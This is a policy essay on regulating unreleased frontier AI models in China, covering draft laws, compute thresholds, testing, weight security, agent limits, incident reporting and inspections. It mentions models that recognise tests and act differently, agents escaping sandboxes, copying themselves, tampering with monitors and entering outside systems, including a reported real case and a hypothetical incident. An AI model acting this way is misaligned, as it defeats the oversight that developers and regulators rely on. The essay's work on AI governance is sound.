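The strictest proposal came from a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, a state research institute, in August 2023. Under its draft, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a new national AI office would keep a "negative list" of sensitive AI products and services. A company would need a permit to develop anything on the list, not just to sell it. The office would choose the entries partly by how much harm could result if someone attacked, tampered with or stole the system, a criterion that applies well to the theft of model weights.

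To get a permit, the company would need a Chinese citizen in charge, specialists in safety and human supervision, and an emergency plan. It would have to apply again if technical improvements changed the risk. If the company developed a listed system without a permit, the office could order it to stop and fine it up to 4% of the previous year's revenue.

The academy's draft also has two provisions that don't depend on the list. Developers would have to run security tests before putting AI "into use" or on the market, and "into use" could cover use by a company's own staff. Developers of foundation models would also need an independent body, with mostly outside members, to supervise their research and development.

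But the negative list covers "products and services", so a developer could argue that a prototype it will never sell is neither. The draft also doesn't settle what belongs on the list. In DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Jason Zhou of Concordia AI calls the draft "hazy" about which abilities count as high-risk. The drafters kept the list in version 2.0 and, according to MLex (2024), combined it with a record-keeping system.

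*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a competing draft from March 2024, relies on supervision more than permits. It would require a licence only where another law or regulation calls for one. Its category of "critical AI" includes foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use. Developers of critical AI would assess its risks every year and report to the authorities, who could carry out random inspections. Developers of general-purpose AI would also have to send the state the results of regular safety assessments, even if they had released nothing.

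However, the 2024 draft excludes "AI scientific research activities", so a company could avoid all of these duties by describing its strongest internal model as research. Lawmakers adopting the draft would need to limit that exclusion, for example to models below a set size that the company does not use for its ordinary work.

Scholars at Nanjing University published a shorter draft in April 2026. AI Safety in China describes it as a 13-page basic law that sets out risk tiers and separate duties for developers, providers, deployers and users, but leaves the details to later rules. It could give ministries the legal grounds they now lack to regulate development, though it would not itself set up tests or inspections.

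None of these drafts is a government bill, and such texts can have little influence. Scholars prepared a draft personal information law for a government office in 2005, but according to DigiChina's forum, little of it survived in the law that took effect in 2021.

### Planning for AI emergencies

One proposal that needs less new law builds on China's system for handling disasters. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) note that the national emergency plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. Zhang and colleagues argue that AI policy is weakest before an emergency begins, and propose "frontier safety policies" to fill that gap.

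Zhang, Kodama and colleagues want regulators to make approval of a public generative AI service depend on passing tests for catastrophic risk and on the developer having a safety policy. The policy would state in advance which dangerous abilities the developer will test for, what result would trigger action and what the developer would then do. For instance, the developer might promise to cut staff access to a model if it can break into a defended network without help.

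Tying the requirement to approval would make it fairly easy to enforce, because the CAC already reviews these services. But it would miss developers that never apply, and others could be checked only after months of internal use. The paper's list of emergency measures includes suspending internal access to a critically dangerous model. To use that measure in time, officials would need to know about the model before the developer files for approval.

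Voluntary policies have a poor record. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report that MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI promised at an international summit in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, but that none had done so when the paper was written. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues also acknowledge that voluntary policies work best against dangers that developers can predict and measure.

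### California, the European Union and Washington

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, is the closest foreign example of such oversight. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state, normally every three months.

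SB 53 gives officials regular information about models that companies may never release, but no power to approve them. Each company chooses its own tests and thresholds, and the maximum penalty is $1 million. The main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they may not cover a well-funded laboratory with few sales. New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

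The EU AI Act imposes stronger duties on the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show compliance, calls for further evaluations at "trigger points" that can include stages of development. But the Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market or into service. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies entered outside systems. Some lawyers argue that the research exemption covers such testing.

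That argument is strong for an isolated prototype, but weaker once thousands of employees rely on the model for daily work, because the company has arguably put it into service. China should settle this question in the text of any new rule. Otherwise a company could classify its riskiest model as research, as it could under the 2024 scholars' draft.

In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department also used export controls that month to make Anthropic withdraw two models, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, which calls this a licensing system in practice. Thirty days would give testers useful time before a launch, but the period is tied to a release date, so it would not cover a model that no one plans to launch.

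### Which models should count

A regulator could decide which models to cover based on the computing power used to train them, what they can do, or how people use them.

| Basis for coverage | When the developer knows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training starts | A small model that learned from a larger one, or an old model with better tools |
| Measured ability | Once there is a version to test | An ability that testers fail to bring out or that the model conceals |
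| Type of use | When staff request access or permissions | Theft of a model that no one is using yet |

Computing power works best for early notice because developers plan it in advance. A common estimate of the operations in a training run is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of training tokens. Suppose the imaginary Hangzhou company plans a model that has 1 trillion parameters, uses 100 billion of them for each token, and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The run needs about 6 × 100 billion × 40 trillion operations, or 2.4 × 10²⁵.

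That is above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk, but below 10²⁶, California's threshold for a frontier model. China would do better to start near the lower figure, since a threshold of 10²⁶ could miss an efficient but dangerous model. It would also have to review the threshold regularly as training methods improve.

Test results should decide how strict the safeguards are. For example, a regulator might require stronger safeguards if a model takes over a simulated company network without help in at least two of ten attempts. Test results are a better basis than DeepSeek's tiers, which can change when a competitor releases a model. A model that is allowed to edit training code or start training runs should face extra limits even if it is below the computing threshold. The 2024 draft's "scale of use" would be a poor requirement for unreleased models if officials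 measured it by the number of users.

A high threshold would limit how much these requirements slow Chinese companies down, because university projects and most start-ups would never reach it. Many of the services on the CAC's list would not need separate reviews before training either, because they run models that other companies trained.

### Telling the state before training

The government could require a permit or only a notice before a large training run. A permit would let officials refuse, but it would also make them responsible for judging a model that doesn't exist yet. Under the academy's draft, the office would have ten working days to check the application and 45 days to decide, with a possible ten-day extension. A company hoping to start on 4 January might therefore have to apply by 27 October. It might also have to apply again whenever an improvement changed the risk.

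A notice is the better starting point. It could give the planned computing power, the location of the machines, the start date, the intended users and the person responsible. The company would update it before giving the model to staff or partners. The EU already has a similar rule, which requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU threshold.

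Ethics review could provide this notice with little new law. MIIT and the science ministry could add any training run above 10²⁵ operations to the list of projects that need a second review and an entry on the national platform. As Geopolitechs points out, China already links ethics compliance closely to algorithm filing and security assessments, which should make it easier to pass the information to the CAC.

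The ministries would also have to end the exemption for projects already subject to filing, and set a deadline for the notice, since registration currently comes after approval.

Amending Article 2 of the Interim Measures would be a clumsier solution. If the CAC simply removed the limit to public services, a company might have to add labels and complaint channels to a tool that only its engineers use. A permit requirement would be harder still to introduce, because it would need a statute or a State Council regulation.

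A register of China's largest training runs would attract foreign spies and commercial rivals. Keeping the notice short would reduce the damage from a leak. It would not have to include the company's algorithms, datasets or test results, so it would reveal less than the application an expert ethics panel already receives.

### Testing before staff use the model

A company should test a model before giving it to large numbers of employees. Most of the testing could stay in-house, but outside testers should repeat the most important parts once a model passes the computing threshold. They should test the version the staff will use, with the same tools and permissions, because refusals and filters on the public version are little evidence of how a helpful-only version will behave.

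Chinese institutions have some experience with relevant tests. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues describe a November 2025 study in which CAICT tested fifteen models that write code and rated two high-risk. One concern was how often amateurs succeeded in producing complete attack code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for severe risks and report the results.

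A company might not want to show an unreleased model to an outside tester that develops competing models, as Shanghai AI Laboratory does. The testers could work on the company's computers and take away scores but not weights or prompts. Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek's model through an API shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a model without having a copy of it.

The filing standard, GB/T 45654-2025, covers only services for the public, so it would need a wider scope to include these tests. TC260 could instead write a separate recommended standard for development, which the ethics panels could use immediately. Making that standard mandatory would raise another scope problem, because mandatory standards apply to products and services. A State Council regulation could require the tests directly and leave TC260 to update the methods.

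Passing safety tests would not prove that a model is safe, because some models recognise tests and behave differently during them. A company should therefore give the model to a small group of staff first, monitor what it does in real work, and only then expand access. It should also repeat the tests when the model gains important new tools, because earlier results would be weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can now run code for hours.

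### Protecting the weights

The company should secure a model's weights as soon as they exist, which may be months before the first full test. It can keep fewer copies, require two people to approve any transfer and limit how quickly data can leave the machines.

Limiting transfer speed matters because weights are large. If the Hangzhou model's 1 trillion parameters take up one byte each, the file is about a terabyte. A thief could send it out in about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second. At 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take more than nine days, giving the company much longer to notice. A thief who can compress the file or carry out a disk would need less time, so a speed limit can't be the only protection.

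The Data Security Law could impose these duties without amendment if the ministries listed frontier model weights as "important data". A technical standard could then set the required level of protection, and inspectors would test that protection against attempted thefts as well as review written policies.

There is a strong case for starting with this part of the regime. Companies already want to keep their weights from competitors, so the rule would mostly make them do more of what they have reason to do. But it would not reduce the danger from authorised users or the model itself.

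### Limiting what the model can do alone

Rules on autonomous use should focus on a few actions that are hard to reverse. For example, a model could freely suggest a bug fix but would need a named person's approval to change its successor's training code, start a large training run or connect to outside systems. The company would log each agent's actions on a separate system that the agent can't edit.

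Human review is more practical when it is limited to code changes that affect model training. Suppose AI agents at a company with 3,000 engineers propose 20,000 code changes a day, and 1% affect training. If each of those 200 changes takes 15 minutes to check, reviewers need 50 hours a day, or about seven full-time employees, which the company can afford. Reviewing every change would take more than 600 people, and most of them would soon be approving changes without reading them.

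Chinese officials have already restricted how some organisations use an AI agent internally. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues report that regulators limited the open-source agent OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies after it spread quickly in early 2026. The national cyber emergency centre warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. These limits applied to organisations the state controls, so they are a weaker precedent for a private laboratory.

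For private companies, the ethics committee could set limits in the approved research plan, and TC260's agent guidance could supply the technical details. The rule should say explicitly that using a model to develop its successor counts as research.

### Reporting accidents and near misses

The reporting duty should depend on what the model did as well as the damage it caused. A company would report an agent that left its isolated environment, copied itself without permission, tampered with a monitor or entered an outside system, even if nobody lost money. Minor mistakes inside the test environment could go into a regular summary.

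| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Four hours for an ordinary company, once the harm is large enough |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, otherwise 15 days |
| New York's law | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for serious cybersecurity breaches |

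For unauthorised actions outside the company, 24 hours is a reasonable deadline for a short first report, with a fuller account after 15 days. A four-hour deadline suits an attack still in progress, but engineers may need longer to work out whether an agent escaped or someone gave it the wrong permissions.

The academy's draft law would require a developer to fix a problem and tell the "AI provider", who would then report it to the government. A model that stays in-house may have no provider, so no one would clearly have to tell officials. Zhang, Yang and colleagues avoid this gap by requiring both developers and providers to report major incidents.

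The CAC could fill the current gap by adding AI escapes to its incident rules, which already have a basis in the Cybersecurity Law. It should also protect companies that report promptly, because otherwise a company whose agent broke into another network would have good reason not to report it. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the 2024 Chinese draft would allow lighter penalties for companies that run a proper compliance system and cooperate.

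### Inspecting a developer without taking its secrets

Reports are more reliable when someone can check them. The 2024 draft would let officials question staff, copy records and inspect sites when they suspected a violation. They could also seize equipment with approval. Random inspections would apply only to critical AI. These powers go well beyond Article 19 of the Interim Measures, which concerns public services.

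Inspectors of an unreleased model would mainly need test results, access logs and a chance to run their own tests on site. They would rarely need to remove the weights, and the rules should forbid this unless the company can't secure them. Both the Interim Measures and the 2024 draft require officials to protect trade secrets. To help enforce that duty, the government could record every file an inspector opens and bar inspectors from joining a competitor for a few years.

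The harder objection is that officials could use a safety inspection to demand more censorship or to punish a company that had fallen out of favour. The CAC polices online speech, and an inspector checking a model's logs for signs of deception could also find employees' private views or politically sensitive training data.

It would help to give technical inspections to a body outside the CAC and to limit them to hacking, biological and chemical weapons, weight security and loss of control. Those limits would offer less protection in China than in a country with independent courts, because the Communist Party leads both the regulators and the judges. This is a good reason to keep the powers narrow and to rely on tests at the company's premises. It is a weaker reason to have no inspections, since the state can already use police and security law to make a developer cooperate, with fewer limits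 on what officials look for.

### Stopping the work

The scope of a halt should match the problem. If an agent misuses one permission, the company can remove that permission. If tests show that the model might escape, the regulator might suspend general staff access while safety researchers continue to study the model in an isolated environment. The regulator should stop a training run only when further training is likely to increase the danger, and should also require the company to secure the existing weights at the same time.

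At present, the power to suspend work on an internal model usually lies with the developer's own ethics committee. Under the academy's draft, the national AI office could call in a developer after finding a major risk, order an outside audit and suspend research. Like a permit requirement, this power should rest on a statute or a State Council regulation.

The same law should limit emergency orders. An order might last seven days unless a panel of outside experts extended it, and the company should be able to appeal to someone other than the official who issued it. Officials could then act quickly without keeping a model offline for months just because nobody wanted to take responsibility for restarting it.

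### A year under the new rules

The Hangzhou company originally planned to give staff access in April and launch publicly in November. Under the illustrative rules above, its year might look like this.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 November | The company gives notice of a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations and applies for ethics review |
| 4 January | Training begins, with security for the weights already in place |
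| 8 February | The company tests the half-trained model |
| 14 March | Training ends |
| 15 March to 5 April | Outside testers examine the unrestricted version, which takes over the simulated network in three of ten attempts |
| 6 April | The company notifies the regulator and gives 200 engineers access on isolated machines |
| 27 April | After the stronger safeguards pass their tests, all 3,000 engineers get access |
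| 18 May | An agent reaches an outside server, so the company cuts its connection and sends a first report within 24 hours |
| 2 June | The company submits a full account of the incident |
| 15 June | It gives notice of the partners' access and their security arrangements |
| 1 September | It files the public version with the CAC and lists the other versions in use |
| November | The public version launches |

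The ethics committee and the expert panel normally have 30 days each, so an application on 1 November should leave enough time before training. Full staff access comes less than four weeks later than the company planned, and the public launch date doesn't change. The delay hurts the company in a competitive market, but the hacking test has just shown that the model in this example can take over a network. A model that passed the test could go to all the engineers on 6 April.

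If the engineers start planning a successor in August, the company sends a new notice before training it. Officials would then know about the next model while the public was still waiting for this one.

### Finding models that no one declares

None of this works if the company skips the notice on 1 November, but a very large training run is hard to hide completely. If the Hangzhou company uses 10,000 AI chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the run takes about 69 days and needs more than 10 megawatts of electricity. Chip suppliers, cloud companies and the local power utility would notice a customer of that size.

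Cloud companies would not necessarily know what a customer was doing. The customer could be using the chips to answer questions for millions of users rather than to train a model, and it could split the work between several sites or rent computers abroad. The government could require cloud companies to report customers who use more than a set amount of computing power over 90 days, then compare the names with the register of notices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues suggest that computing providers watch for AI systems copying themselves without permission, and some of the same monitoring could flag unexplained training runs.

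Computing records would miss smaller models and most internal deployment. A company can train a capable model on a larger one's answers with far less computing power, and giving 3,000 engineers access to a model may look much like any other use of a data centre. Officials could look for indirect signs, such as public training data that came from an unknown model, or research results that a company's declared models couldn't produce. These signs would justify questioning the company but wouldn't prove a violation.

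Employees are the best source of information about unreleased models because they know which models they use. A new law should add the protection against retaliation that the ethics rules lack, and let staff report directly to the technical inspectors. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, which is one of its more useful provisions for overseeing models that outsiders can't see.

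Penalties also have to exceed the benefit of hiding a model. Under the academy's 4% limit, a laboratory with 300 million yuan in annual revenue would face a fine of at most 12 million yuan. The training run above would cost about 166 million yuan at 10 yuan per chip-hour, so the laboratory might treat the fine as a minor expense. A fine tied to the cost of the run would deter it more, as would a temporary ban on filing new public services. Only the fine and the power to stop its work would deter a laboratory with no public services.
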